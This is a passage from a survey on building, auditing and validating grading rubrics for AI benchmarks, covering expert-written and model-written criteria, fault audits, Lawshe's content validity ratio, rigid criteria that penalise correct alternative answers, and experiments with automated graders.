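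Each question went through three rounds of work by different legal experts. They wrote a reference answer first. Several experts then drafted rubrics independently, and reviewers merged them. This protects against omissions better than having a colleague review a finished draft, because a reviewer tends to think about what is already there, while an expert who starts from a blank page may include a point the others forgot.

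Each expert earned between $44.10 and $73.50 per question. The total was $154,000 for 872 questions, or about $177 per question, which matches the pay of three experts at the middle of that range.

Chen and colleagues dropped at least a quarter of those questions after also testing the rubrics on answers from three Qwen3 language models of very different sizes. They flagged a question if the larger models did not clearly outscore the smaller ones. An AI tool then looked for defects such as vague criteria, and legal experts reviewed its revisions. They removed questions whose rubrics still didn't separate the models well.

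This procedure probably catches many bad criteria, but it assumes that a larger model gives a better answer to every question. If a small model gave the best advice, a rubric that correctly rewarded it would look defective. A question that all three models answered well would also be at risk of removal, even if it tested something essential. On the finished benchmark, 141 of 153 pairs of models differed by a statistically significant amount. That may be partly because questions on which models were hard to tell apart had been removed.

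Sharma and colleagues also used three people per task. One wrote the prompt and rubric, another sent back comments until satisfied, and a third made the final adjustments. The 2,800 hours amount to about 28 per task, or a little over an hour per criterion, but they cover the whole benchmark, so writing the rubrics presumably took less. The contributors all had a strong background in science or engineering and knew how to design and evaluate tasks. They chose topics they were familiar with but were not necessarily specialists in them. That may be enough for a question about finding an apartment, but a historian might want a different rubric for a question about the causes of a war.

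Records like these can show that builders took care and spent money, but not that the total score is valid, because everyone involved could carefully apply the same mistaken idea of a good answer. Agreement in later grading doesn't establish validity either. On 50 LexRubric questions, the automated grader and human experts put pairs of models in the same order 90% of the time. Both used the same rubric, so their agreement supports the grader but provides little evidence about the criteria. To test the total score, experts would have to judge whole answers without seeing the rubric.

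### Criteria taken from finished work

Experts may leave out standards so familiar that they no longer notice them. In *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to recover such standards from documents that professionals had already produced. They collected 1,723 public documents from China's financial industry, with at least 20 for each of 57 occupations. They included a document only if its author did roughly the job in question, which ruled out academic papers and regulators' publications.

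A language model listed the qualities of each document, and the builders kept those that appeared in at least 60% of the documents for an occupation. For example, brokers' research reports always include a risk section, even though the instructions for writing a report may not mention it. The model then turned these qualities into criteria with weights of 1, 2, 3 or 5. About 65% of the criteria for a new task came from the list for that occupation, and the rest were specific to the task. Wang and colleagues estimate that this cut the work per task from about four hours to 35 minutes.

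The 60% threshold removes the habits of individual authors, but it measures how common a feature is, not how useful it is. It would exclude an unusually perceptive comparison that might make one report better than the others, while easily passing a standard disclaimer that nobody reads.

FinProBench also departs from the usual rules that each criterion should test a single fact and be self-contained. Splitting a complex financial task into single facts could produce more than 1,000 criteria, so some criteria have several levels. One gives up to 4 points for listing four measures of an investment's risk and performance. Other criteria give credit only if a result is consistent with earlier results in the same document. These criteria aren't self-contained, but they make it harder to earn points with a conclusion that doesn't follow from the analysis.

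When scoring the documents, the builders gave up some of this detail by converting each positive mark to a yes or no. Half the points were enough for a yes, so naming two of the four measures would count as much as naming all four.

Wang and colleagues released 20 tasks, each with a document written by a professional. Criteria taken from that document would almost guarantee that it came first, so the main comparison used criteria from other documents of the same type. The professionals' documents averaged 73.7 out of 100, and three AI agents averaged between 69.6 and 70.3, with overlapping confidence intervals. The professionals' documents lost about a quarter of the points, perhaps because some were weak or because the general criteria asked for things that a particular task didn't need. Practitioners could help to tell these explanations apart, but all the graders were language models.

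### Rubrics written by models

A model might also be able to write criteria from the task prompt alone, without extracting them from documents. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches by extracting standards from a separate set of documents and measuring what share of those standards each kind of rubric covered. In 30 occupations whose documents are common on the internet, rubrics written from the prompt covered 89.2% and those based on documents covered 90.7%. In 27 more specialised occupations, the figures were 78.0% and 99.1%.

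The test favours the document-based rubrics, because the rubrics and the standards they had to cover came from the same types of document. The difference between the two groups of occupations is more informative, and suggests that models have already learned the conventions of widely published work but not all of those that practitioners learn on the job.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether model-written rubrics help a grader choose the better answer. They took 1,147 pairs of answers from existing collections of human preferences, covering tasks that included general chat, coding, science and safety. For each task, two annotators separately wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing either answer, and a senior reviewer combined the criteria the two agreed on. The same model graders judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with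 the human-written one.

Earlier reward models and graders chose the preferred answer in 40% to 47% of cases, worse than chance. Systems designed to use rubrics reached about 58%. Zhang and colleagues report a 27% gap in accuracy between rubrics written by models and those written by people, and giving the models more computation did little to improve their rubrics.

They attribute the gap to requirements the instruction doesn't state. If someone asks for a walking tour for elderly visitors, a good answer should include rest breaks and accessible routes. Models were good at checking explicit instructions but often failed to come up with criteria like these.

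The gap may not be the same size on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was much longer or better formatted, which is why accuracy could fall below 50%. None of the tasks was a professional deliverable, and the graders included small models such as GPT-4o-mini, so stronger graders may do better. Unlike the construction records, though, this experiment checks rubrics against judgments that people made without using a rubric, so it is evidence that the human criteria captured something the models' criteria missed.

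About 39% of the criteria in ResearchRubrics cover points that a well-informed reader would expect but that aren't requested in the prompt. A model that only turned each instruction into a criterion would miss most of these, so it could leave out a large part of the rubric for a research task.

Sharma and colleagues also had a model try to improve human-written criteria. It kept the original content but added definitions and examples, expanding each criterion into a single sentence of about 100 words. Agreement between automated and human graders on yes-or-no verdicts, measured by macro-F1, fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. The experiment tested only one, rather extreme, way of rewriting. The human graders probably used the original wording, in which case some of the fall came from comparing verdicts on criteria with different requirements. Even so, adding requirements to a criterion clearly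 changed what it measured.

Models may be more useful for finding faults in existing criteria, which is how Chen and colleagues used one. Sharma and colleagues did not use models to draft rubrics because they worried that reviewers would be anchored by what the model wrote. A reviewer who starts from a model's list may not notice the unstated requirements missing from it.

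## Audits of finished rubrics: missing, redundant and wrongly weighted criteria

PRBench's reviewers approved criteria one by one, whereas an audit compares the whole rubric with the task. The most detailed audit started with *RIFT*, in which Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) found eight common faults in rubrics for chat, coding, creative writing and research tasks. In the October 2026 version, Aich and colleagues list nine faults and test whether software can detect them.

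Three experts wrote free-form criticisms of 25 rubrics, and a language model grouped these into candidate faults. The experts then revised the list while labelling 60 more rubrics, and stopped when they found no new faults. The examples in the table are adapted from the study.

| Fault | Task | What is wrong with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Summarise a study | 10 points if the summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
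| Ungrounded verification | Add up 30 invoices | 10 points for correct totals, but no list of the totals |
| Non-atomic | Summarise an article | A single 10-point criterion for being clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
| Missing criteria | Write a 200-word email with a subject line | Points only for tone, grammar and spelling |
| Rigid | Write code to read a data file | Accepts only one of several suitable software libraries |
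| Redundant criteria | Write an essay | 5 points each for clear writing, clarity of prose and being easy to understand |
| Hackability | Make a recommendation | 5 points for ten pros and 5 for ten cons, relevant or not |
| Misaligned | Write a haiku about winter | 5 points for five academic citations |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Advise whether to freeze a project for outside review | 5 points for the filename, 1 for the right recommendation |

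The rubric in the last example gives the recommendation only 1 of its 16 points, so a memo with the wrong recommendation can still score 94%. A repaired version gives the recommendation 5 of 9 points, which limits the same memo to 44%.

Three people independently labelled rubrics using the original eight faults and agreed on 87% of labels, with an average kappa of 0.64. They agreed least often, at 80%, on whether a rubric was misaligned or too rigid, which the original list treated as one fault. This was also the most common label for human-written rubrics, applied to 63% of them and 20% of model-written ones. Among human-written rubrics, 47% lacked a criterion for something the task required, compared with 37% of model-written ones. Model-written rubrics more often had subjective or bundled criteria.

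The percentages are consistent with samples of only 19 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics. One of the two human collections was ResearchRubrics, whose rubrics average more than 1,000 words, compared with under 150 for each of the other collections. A rubric gets a label if even one criterion has the fault, so long rubrics have more chances to get one.

There is some evidence that the faults matter in practice. Qi and colleagues compared an automated judge's preferences with people's for two collections of model-written rubrics. The rubrics averaged 3.66 faults where the judge and the people disagreed and 3.15 where they agreed. The correlation between the number of faults and disagreement was only 0.16, perhaps because a simple count gives a trivial overlap the same weight as a missing core requirement.

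### Lawshe's content validity ratio

To say that a weight is wrong, an auditor needs a separate opinion on how much the criterion matters. Aich and colleagues used a method that Lawshe published in 1975 for choosing the items in a test. Each member of a panel marks every item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, give the formula:

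$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

Here $n_e$ is the number of panel members who call the item essential, and $N$ is the size of the panel. (Salisbury University's *Calculating CVR* counts only panel members who responded to the item.) The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the item essential, 0 if half do and −1 if nobody does.

Suppose five paediatricians review the fever rubric. The votes are invented.

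| Criterion | Weight | "Essential" votes | CVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care | 10 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Warns against giving medicine before a doctor has seen the baby | 5 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Suggests light clothing | 2 | 1 | −0.6 |

For the medicine warning, the calculation is (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6. Here the weights and the votes put the criteria in the same order. The orders would differ if the clothing tip were worth 5 points and the medicine warning 2.

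Ayre and Scally calculated how many votes an item needs before chance is an unlikely explanation. If five paediatricians voted by coin toss, all five would call a criterion essential 3% of the time, at least four would do so 19% of the time, and at least three 50% of the time. The usual 5% standard therefore requires all five votes, and only the urgent advice meets it. A panel of eight needs seven votes and a panel of 20 needs 15. Aich and colleagues counted any criterion with a ratio above zero as core, so three votes out of five were enough.

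The ratio measures how many people think a criterion is essential, not how much it matters. If all five paediatricians also considered the medicine warning essential, it would have the same ratio as the urgent advice, even though leaving out the urgent advice is more dangerous.

Averages over a whole rubric also need care. *The content validity index* (2006) examines a related measure, based on experts' ratings of relevance, and finds that nurse researchers combined the ratings in two different ways, often without saying which. If four of five experts rate each item relevant, averaging gives 0.80, while counting only the items that all five rate relevant gives 0.

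### Sixty rubrics damaged on purpose

Aich and colleagues made 720 damaged versions of 60 expert-written rubrics. The rubrics came from GDPval, a benchmark of professional assignments such as reviewing how ambulance crews handled suspected heart attacks, and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of programming and security tasks on a command line. For most types of fault, a language model rewrote some of the criteria, for example by replacing an exact quantity with "sufficiently detailed". A script created gaps by deleting criteria. The main comparison covered every type of fault except miscalibrated weighting. Each damaged rubric in it had one type of fault, which affected about half of the criteria.

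They then measured 17 signals, including the number of criteria, the overlap between them, their relevance to the task and the average content validity ratio. GPT-5.5, not human experts, played all five members of the panel that voted on which criteria were essential.

Damage that made criteria hackable, rigid or misaligned lowered the average ratio by 2.83, 2.04 and 1.85 times the standard deviation of the differences between damaged and clean versions. Ungrounded verification was much harder to detect, with no effect larger than 0.32, and damaging more criteria didn't make it easier. Deleting criteria had no significant effect on the average ratio because the remaining criteria were still sound. Merging pairs of criteria raised the rubric's relevance score, so a writer could improve that score by bundling requirements.

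A classifier that used the signals identified the injected fault 75.0% of the time, against 56.7% for a frontier model asked directly. However, the classifier compared each damaged rubric with its clean original, while the frontier model saw only the damaged rubric and the task. With half the criteria affected, counting the criteria in both versions is enough to identify three of the eight faults, because duplication increases the count by half, deletion reduces it by half, and merging pairs reduces it by a quarter. Someone who counted criteria and guessed among the other five faults would be right about 50% of the time. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the signals are better than a model at checking a single draft.

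For a writer with only one draft, the relevant measure is how well a signal separates damaged rubrics from unrelated clean ones. A hackable rubric had a lower average content validity ratio than a randomly chosen clean one about 87% of the time, a rigid rubric 85% and a misaligned one 82%. These results are good, but about half the criteria in the damaged rubrics were bad, and one rigid criterion among 15 sound ones would barely change the average.

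Asking a model to label the faults also has problems. In the earlier version of the study, Gemini 3 Pro reached an F1 of 0.93 for subjective language by majority vote over five runs. But the experts had found this fault in nearly three-quarters of the rubrics, so labelling every rubric subjective would have scored about 0.84. Only four rubrics were hackable, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both scored zero on that fault.

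### Weights that run against importance

Aich and colleagues also compared weights with the panel's votes in 48 undamaged expert-written rubrics. In 10 of them, the criteria voted less essential had more weight. GPT-5.5 simulated the panel, so the result shows only that its judgments of what matters differed from those of the experts who wrote the rubrics. The same result with votes from human specialists would be strong evidence that experts often set weights badly.

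The simulated panel members differed only in a one-line profile based on the task. For the ambulance review, they were a medical director, a paramedic, a cardiologist, a compliance officer and a records auditor. A profile can shift the model's focus, but it can't supply clinical knowledge the model lacks. The five votes are also unlikely to be independent. If their pairwise correlation were 0.8, they would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes, by the earlier formula for correlated marks. Unanimity on such a panel is therefore much weaker evidence than Ayre and Scally's 3% implies.

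The rubric authors may well be right in some of the ten cases. An expert might give a high weight to the kind of unstated requirement that models often missed in *RubricBench*, or give few points to an essential but easy step because nearly every answer will include it. Some of the ten cases could also be due to chance, because five votes allow only six possible ratios, so many criteria will tie.

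Aich and colleagues repeated part of the damage experiment with three other models, two from Anthropic and one from Google. The average ratio again fell by about two standard deviations or more for hackable, rigid and misaligned criteria, so those results don't depend on GPT-5.5. The repeat didn't cover the backwards weights, and different models can miss the same problems. Asking practitioners about the ten rubrics would be a better test and probably wouldn't cost much.

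### Predicting a verdict without the answer

An automated grader should reach its verdict by comparing the answer with the criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether the criterion alone could predict the verdict. Four small language models answered health questions from the HealthBench benchmark, and a fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether each answer met each criterion. For each answering model, the researchers then trained a classifier on the text of the criteria and the grader's verdicts, without showing it any answers.

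The classifiers' balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of "met" and "not met" verdicts that a classifier predicts correctly, so always guessing the more common verdict scores 0.5. Verdicts on ResearchRubrics could also be predicted better than chance.

The exact figures call for some caution. Bagaria and colleagues report five measures for each of the four models, from both cross-validation and separate test data, and the two sets match to three decimal places in all 20 cases. Independent tests would almost never match so closely. But simpler classifiers also beat chance, so the basic finding is probably sound.

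Such predictions are possible even if the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose half the criteria are easy, with 90% of answers meeting each one, and half are hard, with 10% meeting each one. Anyone who can tell which criteria are hard will predict 90% of the verdicts correctly without seeing an answer. Words like "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria with a "not met" verdict. Some of these criteria may describe faults, which most reasonable answers avoid. Bagaria and colleagues accept that differences in difficulty could explain their result.

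They therefore tested the grader more directly. For 493 criteria, another model wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The grader judged both answers correctly in 37.7% of pairs and both incorrectly in 17.8%. Random guessing on each answer would give 25% for both figures, so the grader did better than chance, but still poorly.

When the researchers reversed a criterion but kept the answer the same, the grader's verdict changed as expected in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Usually the grader marked both versions of the criterion "not met", which isn't always a mistake. For example, an answer that never mentions antibiotics meets neither "recommends antibiotics" nor "advises against antibiotics".

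These results are a good reason not to trust this grader, which is small and dates from 2024, but they don't show that stronger graders ignore answers. PRBench's grader agreed with experts as well as the experts agreed with one another, which it could hardly have done without reading the answers. For a rubric's author, predictability is mainly useful for finding criteria that do little to separate one answer from another.

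### Checking a draft before grading

A rubric's author can look for most of these faults without any answers. To find missing criteria, the author can list what the task requires before rereading the rubric, then check that a criterion covers each requirement. To find redundant ones, Aich and colleagues suggest removing a criterion and asking whether anything changes apart from the points. The wiretapping rubric has three criteria on the officer's expectation of privacy, and by this test it could lose the one that covers both places.

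To check the weights, the author can hide them and ask practitioners who didn't write the rubric which criteria are essential. Votes from five people aren't enough on their own to justify deleting a criterion, but they can show which weights need discussion. A simulated panel could do a first pass, as long as people settle the disagreements. Once the practitioners have named the essential criteria, the author can calculate the rubric's failure score retention.

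A rubric's author can spot hackability more easily by trying to write the laziest answer that would get full marks, such as ten irrelevant pros and ten irrelevant cons for a rubric that only counts them. The author can also give the automated grader a blank answer. If the grader marks any criterion that requires something to be present as met, it can't have based that verdict on the answer.

The signals are probably most useful for comparing drafts, because the earlier draft can serve as the original that the classifier needed. But a revised rubric can pass checks like these and still make grading worse. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that some edits looked natural, preserved the criteria and passed standard validation, but reduced automated graders' accuracy in the intended subject area by up to 27.9% while their benchmark performance held steady. After any substantial edit, the rubric's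 author should therefore have the grader mark some real answers from the intended field.

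## Case reports: correct answers the rubric's authors did not foresee

An expert who writes a rubric usually solves the task first, so the criteria tend to describe that solution. An answer that uses a different approach can lose points for the difference, even if it is better than the expert's. Aich and colleagues call this fault rigidity.

In an invented task, a walk-in clinic expects 18 patients an hour on Monday mornings, and a nurse spends an average of 10 minutes with each. The manager asks for the fewest nurses that will keep the share of patients waiting more than 30 minutes at or below 5%. Three nurses can see exactly 18 patients an hour, which leaves no slack, so the queue would tend to grow. With four nurses, the Erlang C formula, a standard equation for queues with random arrivals, gives a share of 2.5%. An analyst who simulated thousands of mornings would also recommend four.

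| Criterion | Erlang C, four nurses | Simulation, four nurses | "Four", no working |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Uses the Erlang C formula to show that the clinic needs four nurses" | Met | Not met | Not met |
| "States that the clinic needs four nurses" | Met | Met | Met |
| "States that the clinic needs four nurses and supports this with a calculation or simulation of waiting times" | Met | Met | Not met |

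The first version specifies a method, although the manager needs only a number she can trust. The second accepts any method but also gives credit for a guess. The third requires evidence without specifying which kind.

Rewording the method can't repair a mistake in the expert's own solution. Suppose the manager attached a log showing that 40 of the 72 patients in a typical four-hour morning arrive in the first hour. Four nurses can see 24 of them in that hour. That leaves 16 waiting, and the last of them will wait about 40 minutes. An answer that used the log and recommended more nurses would be better than the expert's but would fail all three versions.

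### Sadler's argument against fixed criteria

In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) argues that better drafting can't fully solve this problem. He is writing about university work with no single best answer, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations.

Sadler starts from the fact that any list of criteria is only a sample. Published rubrics for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but one collection drawn from such lists had more than 50 and was still incomplete. Some work will therefore have an important quality that the list omits and the assessor discovers only on reading, which Sadler calls an "emergent" criterion. For example, a legal memo might point out that winning the case would cost the client more than settling it. An assessor who follows the rules strictly can't reward this, because publishing a fixed list implies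 a promise that nothing else will count.

Adding criteria helps only up to a point. Sadler thinks experienced assessors recognise some qualities they can't put into words. He also points out that criteria affect one another. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and a particular combination may matter more or less than the two marks taken separately. Dividing the work more finely makes it harder to see how the parts fit together.

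Sadler proposes a demanding test of criteria that rubric authors can borrow. The criteria fail if anyone can find or write an outstanding piece of work that doesn't excel on every criterion, or a mediocre one that is strong on all of them. He exempts tasks whose agreed criteria cover everything that quality means, such as a problem-solving strategy judged only on whether it works, how efficient it is and how well it copes with difficult cases. The clinic's staffing question is close to this kind of task, but most legal advice isn't.

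His evidence comes from conversations with academics, so it doesn't show how often graders meet such work. Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, observed marking more directly by asking 12 lecturers at two English universities to think aloud while each marked two assignments by their own students. The lecturers judged the work as a whole. Many didn't use the written criteria at all, and the others used them mostly to refine, check or justify a grade they had already reached. This supports Sadler's description of how experts mark, but it doesn't show that their overall judgments were correct. The lecturers also compared students with one another, although the published criteria were supposed to set the standard.

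### Why unstated criteria are a problem too

A student can't contest a criterion that nobody has stated, and two graders may each come up with a different one. Nagl describes a German mock examination in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts using a model solution but no point scheme. On average, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale. Having so many graders widens that gap, but a student given the lowest grade could still reasonably ask what the most generous grader had seen in the script.

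Sadler concedes much of this. He lists known weaknesses of overall marks, including fatigue, bias and the influence of the previous script, and accepts that the faults of fixed criteria don't by themselves justify holistic marking. But he adds that judgments on separate criteria probably share some of these weaknesses. He proposes teaching students to recognise quality by having them judge many pieces of work and explain their judgments. That may make grades easier to understand in a classroom, but it does little to help someone interpret a benchmark score.

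Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, examined 27 publications and found that, with few exceptions, the empirical evidence behind the criticisms was neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. This undermines claims that rubrics usually fail, but it doesn't show that failures are rare. Panadero and Jonsson also conclude that rubrics have more benefits than drawbacks, especially when teachers use them to help students improve. Students can discuss a rubric's feedback with their teacher, which isn't possible when an automated grader scores a benchmark.

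### Rules for alternative solutions

Nagl explains that under German examination law, examiners must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons. The Federal Constitutional Court set out this principle in 1991. A defensible solution with weak arguments can still earn less than a stronger one. Courts check fully whether examiners have marked a defensible answer wrong, but they largely defer to examiners on how persuasive it is. Examiners may depart from a point scheme, which is only an aid.

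Examiners who accept an alternative answer must also decide how many points it can earn. In Nagl's example, question A is worth 4 points and question B is worth 6, but B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate who defensibly answers no has nothing to write about B. If the total stays at 10, this candidate can't score above 40%. If the total falls to 4, a much shorter answer can earn 100%. Nagl recommends a separate path through the rubric, weighted so that equal performance earns equal credit regardless of length. The examiner might, for instance, give extra points for the fuller reasoning that a "no" requires.

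The same problem has appeared in automated grading. BenGER, a benchmark of German legal cases that Nagl helped to build, uses a model to compare each answer with one reference solution. The model's scores correlated at 0.76 with the average of three human graders, but two of the largest sources of disagreement were the answer's presentation and results reached by a different line of reasoning. A fairly high correlation can therefore hide a systematic fault that affects only some answers.

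A Thai study that Nagl reviews shows that automated graders can miss a defensible view even when experts have considered it. Three bar examiners disagreed about how to grade certain answers because the regulations didn't cover the point. Of 26 automated graders, 22 gave scores in or near the range of the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's reading, which was also defensible. The study didn't test alternative solutions, because the examiners disagreed about how to grade the same answers. Nagl searched the literature up to October 2026 and found no automated grader of legal answers that had been tested on such solutions.

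### How LifeSearch words its criteria

Requests for recommendations often have correct answers that a rubric did not anticipate, because several products or plans may suit the same person. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI research agents on 203 practical tasks in Chinese and English, with 4,014 pass-or-fail criteria. For recommendations, the criteria are meant to check whether a report compares the options in depth and respects the user's constraints, not whether it makes one particular choice. A criterion about a specific example is optional unless the user asked for that example.

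The guidelines illustrate this with two fictional subscription plans. One criterion requires the report to choose between Plan A and Plan B, so either choice passes. Another requires it to explain how Plan A's lower fee supports the recommendation under a $25 monthly budget. A report that recommended Plan B for a good reason would fail the second criterion. Failing it is fair only if Plan B exceeds the budget.

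Optional criteria can also lower the score of a correct answer. The automated grader receives labels marking each criterion as essential or optional, but the score depends only on the weights, and every criterion with a positive weight counts in the denominator. Suppose a task has nine criteria with a weight of 1.0 and two optional ones, each naming a particular product, with a weight of 0.5. A report that recommends two other suitable products can't score above 90%. A weight of zero would remove the penalty, but the criterion would then have no effect. Adding optional points only to the numerator, and capping the total score at 100%, would reward the expert's examples without penalising other good ones.

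A researcher asked for literature on locating objects indoors by radio, including classical algorithms. In a published verdict, the resulting report failed a criterion that required it to distinguish three particular algorithms, because it never mentioned one of them, constrained least squares. Wang and colleagues label this requirement implicit, meaning that the task implies it without stating it. A specialist might agree that any good review must include that algorithm, or might see it as one expert's choice. Checking the grader's accuracy wouldn't settle which view is right, because the grader applied the criterion as written.

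### How often does this happen?

Cases like these can show that the failure occurs and how, but not how common it is, because people report only the cases they notice. If no one notices that a valid answer lost points, its score looks like any other low score.

None of the studies above measured how often rubrics mark down correct answers that their writers did not foresee. The closest figures are Qi and colleagues' count of rubrics with misaligned or rigid criteria and a check of 402 LifeSearch verdicts, in which experts initially disagreed about 65 (16%). But a misaligned or rigid criterion may never be applied to a valid answer that it would mark down, and the experts were judging whether reports met the criteria, not whether the criteria were fair.

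Estimating the rate of unfair verdicts directly would require a random sample of "not met" verdicts, including ones that nobody had questioned. Specialists would decide whether each answer had done what the task required. If they found 6 unfair verdicts in a sample of 100, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 13%. That range would be narrow enough to decide whether to spend much of a benchmark's budget on the problem.

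### Comparing the remedies

The costs in this table are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Remedy | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based wording | Low, if the author does it while drafting | Rewards a lucky guess or a bad method |
| List of accepted routes | Moderate, because several experts must solve the task separately | A sound route missing from the list still fails |
| Appeal to a second expert | An expert's time for every disputed answer | Answers that nobody disputes keep the wrong mark |
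| Revision after seeing answers | High, because every answer needs regrading | The rubric comes to fit the systems that supplied the answers |

Outcome-based wording is the first choice when the user needs only a result. In law it can make the problem worse, because a criterion that rewards one conclusion penalises anyone who reaches a different but defensible one. Nagl recommends crediting the argument regardless of its conclusion. The criterion should describe what the task is meant to test, which is a reliable number for the clinic and sound reasoning for the law student.

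The quality of a list of accepted routes depends on how thoroughly its builders search for them. It helps to have several experts work independently, as it did when LexRubric's experts drafted criteria separately. The builders should then combine the experts' lists and check that each route is sound. Keeping only the routes that most experts thought of would remove the unusual solutions that the list is meant to protect.

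An appeal can earn credit for a correct answer that nobody foresaw, but only if someone notices it. Nagl would have the automated grader send any answer that takes an unforeseen path to the examiner, however confident the grader is. German law requires the original examiners to reconsider a grade when a candidate raises a substantiated objection, and they may not delegate this. A second expert is less likely to defend the original solution but may apply a different standard. In a benchmark, the developers of the tested systems have the strongest reason to appeal but little reason to report undeserved points. Benchmark builders who respond only to complaints may therefore favour the developers who complain most.

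### Revising a rubric after seeing the answers

Some rubric faults appear only when answers arrive, as in the clinic example. Nagl's rule for examinations is to issue a new version of the rubric, record the change and regrade every script the change affects. For the clinic, that includes the answers that already passed with four nurses. Regrading only the answer that exposed the mistake would hold candidates to different standards.

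Regrading doesn't remove the risk of fitting the rubric to the systems being tested. Suppose a task has ten equally good routes and the rubric accepts only one. The builders review answers from two systems, find two other good routes, and add them to the rubric. Both systems now get full credit. A new system that used all ten routes equally often would get credit only 30% of the time, although its answers are just as good. The revision corrected real mistakes, but only those that had lowered the first two systems' scores.

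LifeSearch's quality control included a step of this kind, in which Wang and colleagues checked low-scoring tasks for flaws and tightened tasks that were too easy. Both are sensible ways to find bad criteria. But if the scores came from systems that the benchmark later ranked, tightening the easy tasks would remove points where those systems did well, and the benchmark's difficulty would partly reflect their particular strengths. A low top score would then be weaker evidence that the work itself is hard.

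Builders can reduce the risk by revising the rubric using answers from people or from systems they don't plan to rank, then freezing it before the final test. Reviewers should also see some answers that passed, without knowing which system wrote them, because reviewing only failures reveals only criteria that are too strict. Some training methods update the rubric as the model's answers change, but scores from different versions of a benchmark are comparable only if the builders regrade the old answers with the new rubric.

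## Experiments with automated graders: how finely to divide a rubric

Regrading the same answers with a different rubric is also the clearest way to see what changing a rubric does, because differences between answers can't explain the change in scores. This is slow and expensive with human graders but cheap with automated ones, so researchers have used automated graders to test whether a rubric helps at all and how finely to divide it.

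### With and without a rubric

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on spreadsheets that model a company's finances, such as one for the buyout of a video-game publisher. People with training in finance graded the spreadsheets for 10 tasks using a detailed rubric. The correlation between the automated grader's scores and the human grades rose from 0.204 without the rubric to 0.627 with it.

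Adding the rubric also changed how the grader worked. It marked one category at a time, whereas without the rubric it gave a single mark from 0 to 100, following a short prompt by someone with no financial expertise. Some of the gain may therefore come from the experts' knowledge and some from dividing the work. The human graders had used the same rubric, so, as with LexRubric, closer agreement with them is only weak evidence that the criteria are right. People graded only 20 spreadsheets built by AI agents, and in a sample of that size a correlation of 0.627 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 0.84.

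Even with the rubric, the automated grader consistently gave the AI-built spreadsheets higher scores than people did. People gave GPT-5.4 an average of 70.9% on the 10 tasks, while the automated grader gave it an average of 87.5% on all 25 tasks in the benchmark.

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tried to find out which part of a rubric makes it effective. Two language models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then graded all the answers. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, and the choice of grader for 0.2%. More reasoning effort raised the marks one model earned by 14 points out of 100, but changed the marks either model gave by less than one point. More expensive models gave much the same marks.

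The 95.6% is less impressive than it sounds because the calculation counts differences in question difficulty as differences between answers. The 144 answers came from 24 questions, and a hard question lowers everyone's marks.

Lin then regraded the answers to 12 of the questions with parts of the rubric removed. The graders' agreement (an intraclass correlation) was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with only the official answer, and 0.628 with neither the criteria nor the official answer. Scores also rose by 7 points out of 100 when the official answer was missing. Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric, but an official answer without criteria is an answer key, so the experiment supports answer keys more than rubrics.

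It also provides little evidence about work that has no official answer, such as a legal memo. Three of the 12 questions were essays without one, and only five questions separated the six sets of answers enough to show an effect. Removing the official answer made no difference to that separation on a mathematics question and a civics question, which a grader can work out without the key. About two-thirds of the separation disappeared on questions where a grader could only check the answer against the key. The essays received nearly identical marks under every condition, even when the rubric had 26 levels. No human marked them, so it is unclear whether the essays were equally good or the graders couldn't tell them apart.

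The choice of grader can matter much more when there is no official answer. Rao and Callison-Burch had three language models grade 80 chatbot replies on six criteria, such as helpfulness and naturalness. Gemini-3-Flash matched the reference labels 60.4% of the time, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0% and LLaMA-3.1-8B 19.4%, which is no better than chance. The reference labels came from a language model, so these figures don't measure agreement with experts. Still, such a large gap suggests that graders aren't interchangeable. Lin accepts that the examination study doesn't show how weak a grader can be before it stops applying a rubric properly.

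### More criteria, or more specific ones?

Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, took health questions from HealthBench and paired a physician's answer to each with a deliberately bad one. Qwen models of several sizes then scored both answers in four ways:

- one overall mark, with no rubric
- five general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness
- 37 criteria shared by many questions
- criteria that physicians had written for that question.

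When given a rubric, the grader judged each criterion in a separate call. The question-specific criteria favoured the physician's answer most reliably, across grader sizes. The 37 shared criteria also did better than no rubric, but Dhole doesn't claim the same for the five general criteria. Graders often marked broad criteria as met by both answers, which produced many ties.

Ties are so common because five yes-or-no verdicts are too coarse to reliably record a real difference in quality. Suppose a good answer meets each of five general criteria 95% of the time and a bad answer 85% of the time, independently. With equal weights, the good answer wins 46% of comparisons, loses 11% and ties 43%.

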